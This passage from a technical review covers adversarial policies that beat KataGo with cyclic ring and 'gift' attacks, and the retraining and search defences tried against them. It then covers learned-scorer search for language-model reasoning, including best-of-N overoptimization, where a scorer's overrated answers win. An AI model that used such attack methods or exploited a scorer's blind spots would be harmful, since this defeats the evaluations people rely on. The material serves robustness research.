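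The protection did not last once the adversary could adapt. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the retrained networks, it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. The second figure is only seven wins, so the true rate could be from about 7% to 33%. The adversary still captured rings, but set them up slightly differently.

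The developer kept adding ring positions, including some that online players had found, and the share of games starting from them grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned an adversary against a series of KataGo releases over several months. It beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The adversary nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, and the researchers suspect it had to specialise because retraining had left fewer weaknesses.

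In February 2024 the developer added positions from this adversary too, and the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which forms larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

The large-ring adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, without having trained against it. The adversary trained for that network won only 27%, so the network had a more serious weakness than the earlier attack had found. KataGo's developer plausibly attributes this to the variety of ring fights, which differ in the size of the ring, the number of liberties, the safety of the group inside and many other ways. An adversary that already wins with one or two combinations of these gains little by finding others.

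Pelrine, the Go expert, also found the large rings easier to use. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the specialised attack, but beat it at 4,096 visits on the third attempt with large rings.

### The gift attack

To look for non-cyclic attacks, Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary from an early version of the original, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by exploiting the rule against repeating a board position.

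In this attack, KataGo adds a second stone to one of its own, and the adversary can then capture both. KataGo would normally capture one stone in return, but here that would recreate the position from before KataGo added the second stone, so the rules forbid it. The adversary uses the extra move to rescue a group that had been dead.

KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change between versions of the repetition rule. The same shape is common in ordinary games, where it is usually harmless. The developer's best guess is that the network generalised from those games and did not learn the rare exception.

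The gift attack works much less well when KataGo searches more, and its win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. The developer points out that the loss is only two or three moves away. Pelrine reproduced the attack against KataGo without search but failed to do so at 256 and 512 visits. The attack works only if KataGo searches the gift enough to choose it but not enough to find the reply, which becomes harder to arrange as the search budget grows.

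Retraining also worked against this adversary. After the developer added positions from the adversary's games to the training data, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried to automate the process. In each round, they retrained a KataGo network against the latest adversary, then retrained the adversary against the new network. The network played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so it faced attacks far more often than KataGo's official networks did in training. After nine rounds, it was about 107 Elo points weaker than the June 2022 network at 4,096 visits, but still clearly superhuman.

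The networks quickly learned to beat the adversaries they trained against, winning more than 95% of games with 256 visits. They also continued to beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But they still relied on search, and often lost with four visits. Retraining gradually reduced the amount of search they needed. During the last round of defence, the network's win rate with eight visits rose from 49% to 74%, while its win rate with 300 visits stayed at about 97%.

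The ninth network had trained against eight versions of the cyclic attack but did not learn a defence that covered the ninth. The ninth adversary won 59% of its games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The adversaries' rings differed from round to round in size, location and the stones inside them, but these differences barely matter to a person. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur could defend against the cyclic attacks virtually every time by capturing the stones inside the ring first.

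The team also trained two adversaries against the final network without using the networks from earlier rounds. One leaves many of its own stones in atari (open to immediate capture) and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other passes on its first few turns and won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

The results after nine rounds may understate what this method could achieve. Training adversaries against a searching network required so much computation that the adversaries in rounds five to eight never trained against a network using more than 64 visits. Most of them did badly once the network searched a little, so the later networks had little practice against attacks that worked at high visit counts.

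### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo's networks were convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points on the board. The other programs known to be vulnerable to the cyclic attack were probably convolutional too. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is alive, which fails on large rings.

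To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, a network that divides the board into small patches and lets every patch use information from every other patch within a single layer. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at about the level of a top professional. This is the program that played Ryan Li, and it won two of its three games against professionals.

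The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, despite having trained only against KataGo. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. A convolutional network trained in a similar way was also highly vulnerable to the fine-tuned adversary, so the attack did not depend on a flaw specific to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as self-play made them stronger.

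These results are good evidence that convolution does not cause the weakness, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. The team did not add ring positions to the transformer's training, so it did not test the new architecture and retraining together.

Search could still correct some of the transformer's mistakes. In one ring position on an 11 × 11 board, Black is winning, but the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% with 512 visits. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. In the original position, searching with 2,048 visits lowered the estimate to 6.5%.

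### What more search adds after retraining

The table shows how quickly the win rates of different attacks fall as KataGo searches more. The last column gives KataGo's average Elo gain per doubling of its search budget, calculated from the win rates.

| KataGo network | Adversary | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search | KataGo's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no ring training | Original cyclic | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10,000,000 | 40 points |
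| May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 55 |
| December 2023 | Specialised cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| May 2024 | Large-ring cyclic | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 35 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
| After nine rounds | Atari cyclic | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 270 |
| After nine rounds | Passing cyclic | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 305 |

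Against the five more durable attacks, each doubling of search gained KataGo roughly 30 to 70 points, whether or not the network had trained on rings. Wang and colleagues' estimate for ordinary play implies a gain of more than 140 points per doubling. The search budgets and numbers of games vary too much to rank the five attacks, but there is no clear sign that retraining makes extra search more effective against a new attack that works at high budgets.

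Tseng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a better comparison. They gave each network more search and measured how quickly it improved against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. All the defended networks needed more search to beat their strongest adversaries than to beat the copy. Search was fairly effective against the gift and atari attacks.

The length of the trap probably explains part of the difference. The gift attack takes only two or three moves. In the atari attack, the adversary threatens to split a connection in the ring, KataGo protects the connection, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. In other cyclic attacks, KataGo can make its decisive mistake much earlier before the capture.

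The amount of search the adversaries faced in training does not explain why some attacks hold up against more search and others fade. Tseng and colleagues trained none of their new adversaries against KataGo with more than 1,024 visits, yet some still won often at 65,536. The researchers suggest that an adversary's starting point matters. The gift and atari adversaries both began from the early version without a ring attack, while the three durable ones began from adversaries that already beat KataGo with search. However, the passing adversary also began from a strong cyclic adversary, and its attack still faded.

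The adversaries' larger search, 600 visits per move against KataGo's 512, does not fully explain why the attacks that faded had worked at that setting. The gift, atari and passing adversaries still won 13% to 29% of their games against KataGo at 512 visits when they did no search at all.

A network can also look safe at high budgets because the attacker's training started from the wrong point or stopped too early, as the original adversary's late success against search showed. At 4,096 visits, the ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final network, while the atari adversary won 4%, which alone would have suggested that the network was nearly secure.

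Retraining can remove a weakness even when the program searches very little, but only after someone has found it. Search can catch a short trap that nobody has seen before, but it takes extra computation on every move. A network with both was much harder to exploit than one with neither, but newly trained adversaries still beat it.

### KataGo's networks since 2024

The May 2024 network appears to be the newest that researchers have attacked with a specially trained adversary. KataGo began releasing larger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not test them because that would have required changing their attack software.

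KataGo has changed a lot since then. In April 2026 it started using a still larger network for self-play, trained by an outside contributor and the company ZhiziGo. On 29 July 2026, the project released the first official version that supports transformers and described the new models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. It plans to use them for self-play too.

No one seems to have published how often newly trained adversaries beat the 2025 and 2026 networks. The vision transformer's losses are a reason to doubt that changing the architecture alone will solve the problem. KataGo's transformers may do better if they also train on the ring positions that the project has collected since 2022, but only a new attack would show how much better.

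Recent games against people don't settle the question either. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap, apparently by ordinary strong play (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). In August, Ke Jie, a winner of eight major titles, said that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing strange, messy moves, even after giving the program nine extra stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remarks closely match Pelrine's earlier wins and are weak evidence about the newest networks.

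## Searching a language model's reasoning steps with a learned scorer

Researchers had to train adversaries to find the positions that KataGo misjudges, but a language model that searches through its own reasoning can run into its scorer's mistakes without an attacker. The search keeps whatever the scorer rates highest, including steps it rates too highly. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems with known answers, where researchers can check whether a highly rated line of reasoning was right.

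### Beam search and MCTS on written reasoning

A step in these searches is usually a line or paragraph of text. Unlike the legal moves in Go, the possible next steps are too numerous to list, so the model writes a few candidates and the search considers only those.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, called the beam. With a beam of eight and 64 candidates per step, it works like this:

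1. The model writes 64 possible first steps.
2. The scorer rates them, and the search keeps the best eight.
3. The model writes eight continuations of each, which gives 64 longer partial solutions.
4. The search keeps the best eight again, and repeats this until all eight have reached an answer.

The scorer may be a process reward model (PRM), which judges whether the steps are correct, or a value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. Beam search never goes back to a partial solution it has dropped, so one wrong rating can make it miss the right answer.

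Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can return to an earlier reasoning step and try a different one. It works as it does in Go, except that the language model writes the possible next steps. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) uses a value model to score unfinished solutions. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) instead has the language model finish each solution before a process reward model (PRM) scores it.

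Search helps most on long problems. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Only about one complete solution in a million will be right, but a search that always keeps a correct partial solution needs just a few candidates per step. In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove an advantage of this kind for a beam search that ranks partial solutions by the probability the model assigns them and filters out rare candidates. The proof assumes that the correct partial solution is always more probable than any other of the same length. They also construct a problem where this assumption fails and a beam search that keeps only one partial solution at each step drops the correct one at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it takes.

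### Where guided search falls behind

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes many independent solutions. The paper tested the language models Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). It measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was right.

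On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model beat repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one finished solution. It had fallen behind by the time each produced 16 solutions, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, repeated sampling needed only four solutions to overtake search with a value model, and it led by about 20 points at 32. Search lost even though it used more computation, generating eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept.

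The gap was widest on hard problems, where search should help most. With DeepSeekMath and a value model, search with 32 solutions trailed by about 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and 24 on the hardest. When the researchers left the hardest level out of training, search trailed by 33 points there.

To find out where the searches went wrong, Yu and colleagues had the model finish each partial solution several times, and counted the partial solution as valid if any attempt reached the right answer. They did this for value-model searches with a beam of eight and 64 candidates. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the model wrote at least one valid partial solution at some step, but the scorer ranked all the valid ones too low to keep. In the rest, the model failed to write a valid one at some step. These shares are approximate because a flawed partial solution can lead to the right answer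 by luck, and every attempt to finish a valid one can fail.

Choosing partial solutions partly at random worked better than always keeping the eight with the highest scores. Even when the scores had little influence on the choice, the search kept a valid partial solution about 6 percentage points more often on MATH, and 11 points more often on the hardest level when that level was left out of training. This could happen even if the scores were informative, because the search needs only one valid partial solution among the eight. The top eight may often be near-copies that share a mistake, while a random eight are more varied.

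Coverage also favours repeated sampling. Coverage equals accuracy only if there is a reliable way to recognise the right answer, such as a program that checks formal proofs. Otherwise a scorer has to pick one of the 32 solutions, and it may pick a wrong one.

### Search compared with best-of-N

Cinquin and colleagues compared methods by the accuracy of a single final answer. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its matching PRM on 23 sets of mathematics and science problems. Best-of-N used the PRM only to choose among eight finished solutions.

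| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 210 million |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |

The differences between the first three methods were not statistically significant. MCTS had a lower average partly because of one set of problems, on which it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS would average 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%. So MCTS roughly matched best-of-8, but it generated about 11 times as much text.

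The PRM's scores were less reliable in the middle of a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-N and this version of MCTS avoid much of this problem because they rely on scores for finished solutions. Greedy best-first search, which always continues the highest-rated partial solution anywhere in the tree, reached an answer only about half the time.

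In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse a search that keeps only the highest-rated partial solution at each step. As in best-of-N, extra candidates at a step can help or hurt. Small errors add up over many steps, so if each step has a 5% chance of losing every route to the right answer, only about 60% of searches still have one after ten steps. A wider beam, which keeps several partial solutions, helps because the search then loses every good candidate only if several bad ones outrank them all.

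Search did better in other experiments. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), beam search solved 51.8% of MATH problems and best-of-64 solved 42.4%, with the same model, scorer and number of scorer calls. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that choosing among nine candidate actions per step, instead of generating only one, raised success on two tests of AI agents, by 7 points to 55.7% on TauBench and by 4.5 points to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. Success rose steadily between one and nine candidates, but the searches that failed in Yu and colleagues' tests used far more.

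### Why best-of-N can improve and then get worse

Best-of-N uses the scorer only once, but a large enough N can still make its answers worse. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are right and score 0.80, 69% are wrong and score 0.30, and the remaining 1% are wrong in an unusual way that earns a score of 0.95. Best-of-N is right if the sample contains at least one right answer and none of the overrated ones, which has probability

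0.99^N − 0.69^N

The chance that best-of-N returns a correct answer is 30% with one sample, 88% with ten and 37% with 100. With 1,000 samples, it almost always returns a wrong answer that the scorer overrates. These overrated answers contribute only about 0.009 to the scorer's mean squared error of 0.083, so an ordinary test of its accuracy could easily miss them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. A large reward model stood in for human judgement, and they trained smaller scorers to imitate it. They then picked answers with the smaller scorers and measured true quality with the large one. Relative to an unselected answer, the quality of the best of n followed

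R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection moves the output away from the model's usual answers, α reflects the initial gain and β the harm from selecting too hard. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The researchers chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it with up to 60,000. Because d grows slowly, from about 2.4 at 1,000 answers to 3.2 at 60,000, the decline may appear only after a lot of sampling. Larger scorers had a smaller β.

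Random noise in the scores does not necessarily cause a decline in quality. If true quality is normally distributed and the scorer adds independent, normally distributed noise, answers with higher scores always have higher expected quality, although the gain is smaller than the score suggests. If quality and noise have equal variance, each extra point of score adds half a point of expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the scorer's training data. For example, a scorer may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

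Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on how much worse best-of-N can be than a better way of answering the same prompt. With enough samples, and up to a constant factor, the loss in true reward is at most

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

R is now the maximum reward, and ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on the model's ordinary answers. C measures how rarely the model produces the better answers. If the better method always gives one particular answer, and the model gives it 1% of the time, C is 100. As N grows, the first term shrinks because the sample is more likely to include a good answer, while the second grows because the sample is also more likely to include an overrated one. They also prove that on some problems the loss does grow roughly as √(N · ε²), so a better proof could not remove the second term in general.

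### A more cautious way to choose

Huang and colleagues propose a rule that limits how strongly a high score can favour a rare answer. A parameter β, unrelated to Gao and colleagues' β, sets how strict this limit is.

1. Sample N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) is 1.
3. Sample again, one answer at a time. Reject answers that score at or below λ, and accept any other with probability (score − λ)/(R − λ). Return the first accepted answer.

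If none of the next N answers passes, the rule returns one more sample without checking its score.

With enough samples, an answer's chance of being returned is its original probability multiplied by max(0, (score − λ)/β). In the example above, setting β to 0.1 gives a cutoff λ of about 0.48. The rule then returns a right answer about 95% of the time and an overrated one about 5% of the time, and further sampling barely changes these figures. If β is 0.001, however, the rule returns only overrated answers, and if β is 0.5, it is right only about half the time.

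The guarantee limits the loss, again up to a constant factor, to

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β

N must be at least roughly R/β, times a logarithmic factor. The best choice, β = ε/√C, reduces the bound to a constant times √(C · ε²), and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly with C and ε. In practice people rarely know C or ε, so they must tune β. Results that start out better than the bound guarantees can still get worse with more samples, but not worse than the guaranteed level.

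In tests on GSM8K, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the cautious rule's accuracy stayed roughly level once N was large enough. The guarantee protects less well against an attacker who chooses the prompt, because ε is the scorer's error on that prompt. An attacker could look for prompts where the error is large, for which the bound allows a large loss.

### Fixing the search without changing the scorer

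More search can also hurt because of how the search divides its budget. Ugadiarov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, trained a value model for it, and ran an AlphaZero-style search on GSM8K and Game24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. They then developed ReSCALE, a version of the search that chooses steps differently but uses the same language model and value model.

| Search | Budget | GSM8K accuracy | Game24 accuracy |
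|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style | Small | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| AlphaZero-style | Medium | 56.7% | 84.3% |
| AlphaZero-style | Large | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| ReSCALE | Small | 55.1% | 71.6% |
| ReSCALE | Medium | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| ReSCALE | Large | 58.4% | 85.3% |

The figures are averages over several search settings. The standard search's decline on GSM8K is fairly clear, since accuracy typically varied by less than a point between settings. The evidence is weaker on Game24, where accuracy dropped by only 1.4 points and varied by about a point.

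When the standard search gave a wrong answer, it had usually visited a few steps too often and the alternatives too little. Larger budgets made this worse. ReSCALE uses Sequential Halving to divide its visits more evenly at the start of the tree. With eight candidate steps and 24 visits, it visits each candidate once and drops the worse half, visits each of the remaining four twice and drops the worse two, then visits each of the last two four times before choosing one. It also adds random noise when choosing the initial candidates and uses a different selection rule deeper in the tree.

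In one GSM8K setting, ReSCALE scored 60.1%. Replacing Sequential Halving with the standard rule lowered the score by 4.7 points, while removing the noise lowered it by 1.7, so the way Sequential Halving divides visits seems to account for most of the gain.

Joo and Klabjan also improved a search without retraining its scorer. Their rule keeps partial solutions that score well but differ from one another, because a scorer is likely to misjudge similar solutions in the same way. With 64 candidates on a 500-problem sample of MATH, the rule raised accuracy from 76.6% to 78.8% with one language model and from 66.4% to 70.2% with another.

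### Finding out whether the scorer or the search is at fault

An experiment can separate the two causes by changing one and keeping the other fixed. ReSCALE changed the selection rule but kept the same scorer, and accuracy stopped falling, so the old rule was at least part of the problem. This doesn't show that the scorer was accurate, because the new rule may help partly by letting fewer of the scorer's mistakes decide the answer.

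*AgentV-RL* (2026) makes the opposite comparison, using best-of-N throughout and varying the scorer. As N rose from 32 to 128 on the 500-problem sample of MATH, accuracy with a weak scorer went from 53.0% to 51.0%, a drop small enough to be chance. With a stronger scorer, it rose from 73.8% to 79.0%. The extra samples therefore included correct answers that the weak scorer failed to select.

The clearest way to test whether the scorer or the search method causes a failure is to use a perfect scorer. For problems with known answers, researchers can approximate one by finishing each partial solution many times and keeping those that can still succeed. Yu and colleagues did this for the first step of their search. As the number of candidates grew, perfect selection kept a valid one on more problems, while selection by the learned scorer improved only slightly, levelled off or got worse. The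 learned scorer caused this growing gap. If accuracy still falls with a perfect scorer, the search method must be the cause, and Nguyen and Ramanujan's proof shows that this can happen in MCTS.

Researchers can also record where a search lost the right answer. If the model never wrote a valid step, a better scorer or selection rule could not have helped. If the search rarely visited a valid step that the scorer rated well, the selection rule is the likely cause. If the search visited the step often but the scorer kept rating its continuations too low, the scorer is the likely cause. Ugadiarov and colleagues report visit counts that point to the selection rule, but they did not test either search with a perfect scorer, so it is unclear how many of ReSCALE's remaining mistakes come from the scorer.

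## Tree search that accounts for the evaluator's uncertainty

Most searches treat every score as equally reliable. Several recent methods also estimate how wrong each score might be, and use both the score and the estimate to guide the search. If these estimates are accurate, the search can treat an unfamiliar position or line of reasoning more carefully than a familiar one with the same score.

A score can be reliable even when the outcome is uncertain. If a language model correctly finishes a partial solution half the time, a score of 0.5 is exactly right. What matters here is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data. One way to estimate it is to compare several versions of a scorer that fit the training data about equally well. Suppose two versions both give a partial solution a 50% chance of being finished correctly. The variance of the outcome is 0.5 ×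 0.5 = 0.25, and none of it comes from disagreement between them. If they give 20% and 80% instead, the average is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.09 of it comes from disagreement, and only that part suggests that the score is unreliable.

### Optimism, pessimism and further evaluation

Suppose option A scores 0.70 with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 0.02, and option B scores 0.65 with an uncertainty of 0.15. An optimistic search adds the uncertainty to the score, gets 0.72 for A and 0.80 for B, and explores B. A pessimistic search subtracts it, gets 0.68 for A and 0.50 for B, and chooses A. A search can also delay the choice and use more computation to evaluate B.

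Optimism makes sense when trying an option takes little computation and reveals how good it is, while pessimism makes more sense when the program is about to commit to a move or an answer. The two can conflict, because optimism draws the search towards overrated options and pessimism makes it drop unusual but good ones. Further evaluation avoids this conflict, but only helps if it adds new information.

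In a two-player game, being cautious about one's own position means treating the opponent's uncertain moves as possibly strong. When KataGo's evaluation of an adversary's move is uncertain, its search should therefore examine that move more closely. This could help against the cyclic attack, where KataGo's search probably neglects some of the adversary's best moves.

### Epistemic Monte Carlo tree search

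Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, carry uncertainty up the tree along with the scores. When a visit reaches a new position, the program estimates the position's value and the variance of that estimate. If the position is T moves below the move in question, the visit sends back a variance of

Σ γ^(2j) · Var(reward j) + γ^(2T) · Var(value)

where the sum runs over the rewards on the way and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In Go, the program knows the rules, so the rewards add no uncertainty and only the last term remains.

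The uncertainty of a move is then the average of the standard deviations from the n visits below it:

σ(a) = (1/n) Σ √(variance of visit i)

This average doesn't shrink just because n grows. Oren and colleagues designed it this way because all the scores come from the same network and may share an error.

The search replaces Q(a) in its selection formula with Q(a) + β · σ(a). A positive β makes the search optimistic. Oren and colleagues suggest a negative β for cautious uses, but their experiments test only a positive β, as a way to explore during training.

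In one experiment, an agent had to write short programs in Subleq, a language with a single instruction, and got a reward only for a correct program. The two tasks had up to about a trillion possible states. On the harder one, the optimistic search found a correct program in far fewer attempts than ordinary AlphaZero. The optimistic search did best when it counted a program as new only if the program's output was new. In a grid puzzle where small penalties discourage the agent from approaching the only large reward, ordinary AlphaZero succeeded only once, on the smallest grid, because its initial data happened to include a solution.

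Optimism works in training because the agent tries the uncertain option, sees what happens and learns from it, but a search during a game usually gets only more scores from the same network. The method might still protect a Go program indirectly, by making self-play visit unusual positions such as rings.

Vadocz (2024), in *Exploration When Everything Looks New*, tested this kind of training in Tak, a two-player board game. The agents visited more distinct positions but were no stronger than agents that explored at random. Vadocz used only one to three training runs per setting and compared the agents with one another, so the agents trained this way may still have become harder to exploit.

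The main difficulty was deciding which positions were new. Vadocz first tried a neural network that should give larger outputs for unfamiliar positions, but even after much tuning it could not distinguish positions in the training data from others. An exact record of past positions worked as intended, but after a few moves nearly every position was new. The same would be true in Go, so an exact record would not single out rings. A measure that treats similar positions alike might, but only if it separates rings from ordinary large groups, and KataGo's failure suggests that this is hard to learn.

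### How KataGo weights uncertain scores

KataGo's documentation describes a different approach, which the program has used since June 2021. During training, the network learns to predict the squared difference between its short-term value estimate and a weighted average of the values that the search finds over the following turns. Each turn counts for 5/6 as much as the one before, so the average has a horizon of roughly six turns.

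During play, KataGo gives less weight to scores with a higher predicted error. Suppose one position scores 0.90 with a predicted error of 0.05, and another scores 0.30 with a predicted error of 0.15. The ordinary average is 0.60. With weights inversely proportional to the predicted errors, the first score counts three times as much as the second, and the average is 0.75. KataGo also adds a small minimum error so that no single score can dominate the average.

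The same weights replace the visit counts in the selection formula. A visit with a very uncertain score might count as only a third of a visit, so the move's exploration bonus falls more slowly and the search returns to it sooner. KataGo therefore searches uncertain moves more without directly raising or lowering their scores. According to the documentation, the predicted error is low in calm positions and rises during unresolved fights.

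The same release made the amount of exploration depend on how much the scores below a position vary. Together, the two changes made KataGo about 75 Elo stronger, or about 50 compared with an older version whose exploration constant had been tuned. The documentation does not give separate figures for each change.

Both changes may do little against rings. The predicted error depends on what happened in self-play, where rings were rare before the developer added them. If KataGo's search kept rating the ring as safe for the next several turns, training would treat the network's original estimate as accurate. The six-turn average also gives little warning if the search's estimate collapses much later. The turns after the collapse carry about 23% of the average's weight if it comes eight turns later, and about 0.01% if it comes 50 turns later.

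Adjusting exploration to the variation in scores could even make the problem worse. When nearly every score is 99%, the variation is tiny, so the search explores less and small differences between scores have more influence. This is sensible if the scores are right, but it could help the adversary, which needs KataGo to overlook moves that look slightly worse than the alternatives.

Another method, added to KataGo in June 2023, looks more promising. KataGo trains a second policy network mainly on positions where the next few turns went surprisingly well for the player to move, relative to the predicted error. The search uses this optimistic policy for both sides, so it can also consider surprising moves by the opponent. According to KataGo's documentation, the method adds 40 to 90 Elo points in ordinary play. However, the policy still has to learn from surprises that occur in training, and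 newly trained adversaries beat KataGo networks released after the method was added. Those matches did not measure how much the optimistic policy helped.

### Sampling from an uncertain value model

For language models, Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, tried to fix the tendency of guided search to fall behind repeated sampling as the number of solutions grows. Their value model scores a partial solution as

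v = x · b + x · (W + W₀) · ζ

where x is the model's internal representation of the text, a list of numbers, and b is a set of weights that gives the usual score. The second part adds uncertainty. W₀ contains fixed random weights, and ζ is a random list of ten numbers that changes with each draw. Training adjusts W to cancel out W₀ on the training data. On familiar text, the two nearly cancel and every draw gives a similar score. On unfamiliar text, W₀ still has an effect and the scores vary.

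The search chooses partial solutions with Group Thompson Sampling. It draws one ζ, scores every candidate with it and keeps the one with the highest score, then repeats this with new draws until it has enough different candidates. The chance that a draw selects a candidate equals the model's probability that the candidate is the best one. Candidates with uncertain scores are therefore sometimes selected, but they don't always displace candidates that reliably score well.

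Yu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with Mistral 7B, again measuring coverage.

| Method | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary value-guided search | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Uncertainty-aware search | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

With 16 solutions, the new method made up nearly all of ordinary search's shortfall, but it did not beat repeated sampling, which is simpler and needs less computation. With only one solution, it did worse than ordinary search.

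Some of the improvement may come from randomness rather than the uncertainty estimates. The same researchers had found that choosing candidates partly at random helps. In the new experiments, always keeping the candidates with the highest score plus uncertainty did worse than ignoring uncertainty. Ranking candidates by their probability of being best did better than that, and sampling them according to this probability did better still. A fair test would compare the method with an equally random choice that ignores uncertainty.

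Yu and colleagues report that the method was ineffective on MATH, where the value model was weaker. They also point out that a score can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low, a problem they did not try to solve.

### Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search

Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, estimate a PRM's uncertainty using dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network. They leave dropout on while the PRM scores a partial solution and repeat the scoring several times. They use the average of these results as the score and the variance as the uncertainty.

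In one of their examples, the PRM gave an incorrect step a score of 0.85 and a correct step 0.76. The variances were 0.032 and 0.001, so the standard deviations were about 0.18 and 0.03. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 0.67 and 0.73, so a pessimistic search would pick the correct step. An optimistic search would add it instead, which increases the incorrect step's lead. In another example, the PRM gave a correct but unusually worded step a low score with high variance, so optimism would have helped. High variance indicates that a score may be wrong, but not whether it is too high or too low.

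Their search handles uncertain steps by scoring the promising ones again:

1. Score each candidate seven times with dropout.
2. Label it uncertain if the variation exceeds a cutoff of 0.003. The paper applies this to the standard deviation, but that would flag even its example of a reliable score, so the cutoff presumably refers to the variance.
3. Add a bonus to each uncertain candidate's average score. Select the candidate for more scoring if the total is no more than 0.04 below the best average among the reliable candidates.
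4. Divide the extra scoring passes among the selected candidates, with more for those with higher totals.
5. Divide the new continuations among all candidates according to their updated average scores.

The bonus is 0.3 · √(2 ln t / K), where t is the reasoning step and K is the number of scoring passes. It doesn't include the variance. Every candidate has had seven passes at this stage, so they all get the same bonus and their order doesn't change. Its only effect is to loosen the test for extra scoring. At the fifth reasoning step the bonus is about 0.20, so an uncertain candidate qualifies if its average is within about 0.24 of the best reliable candidate's, instead of 0.04. The bonus cancels out when the search divides the extra passes, and the search doesn't use it to allocate continuations.

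Extra dropout passes estimate the PRM's average score more precisely, but they don't check whether the reasoning is correct. If the incorrect step in the example has a true average of 0.85 with dropout, more passes will bring the estimate closer to 0.85, and the search will still give that step more continuations than the correct one.

An adaptive version uses a small neural network, the controller, to choose the settings that were previously fixed. Before each allocation, the controller uses the search depth, the remaining budget, and summaries of the scores and uncertainties to set the uncertainty cutoff, the margin, the two budgets and how strongly each budget is weighted toward high scores. It is first trained to imitate the fixed rule and then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus a penalty of up to 0.05 for the computation used.

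### Results on MATH-500 and AIME24

The table shows average accuracy across 15 combinations of five language models and three PRMs, with budgets from 4 to 256 candidate solutions. MATH-500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH, and AIME24 has 30 harder competition problems. DORA is an earlier method that tries to avoid using its budget on similar lines of reasoning.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
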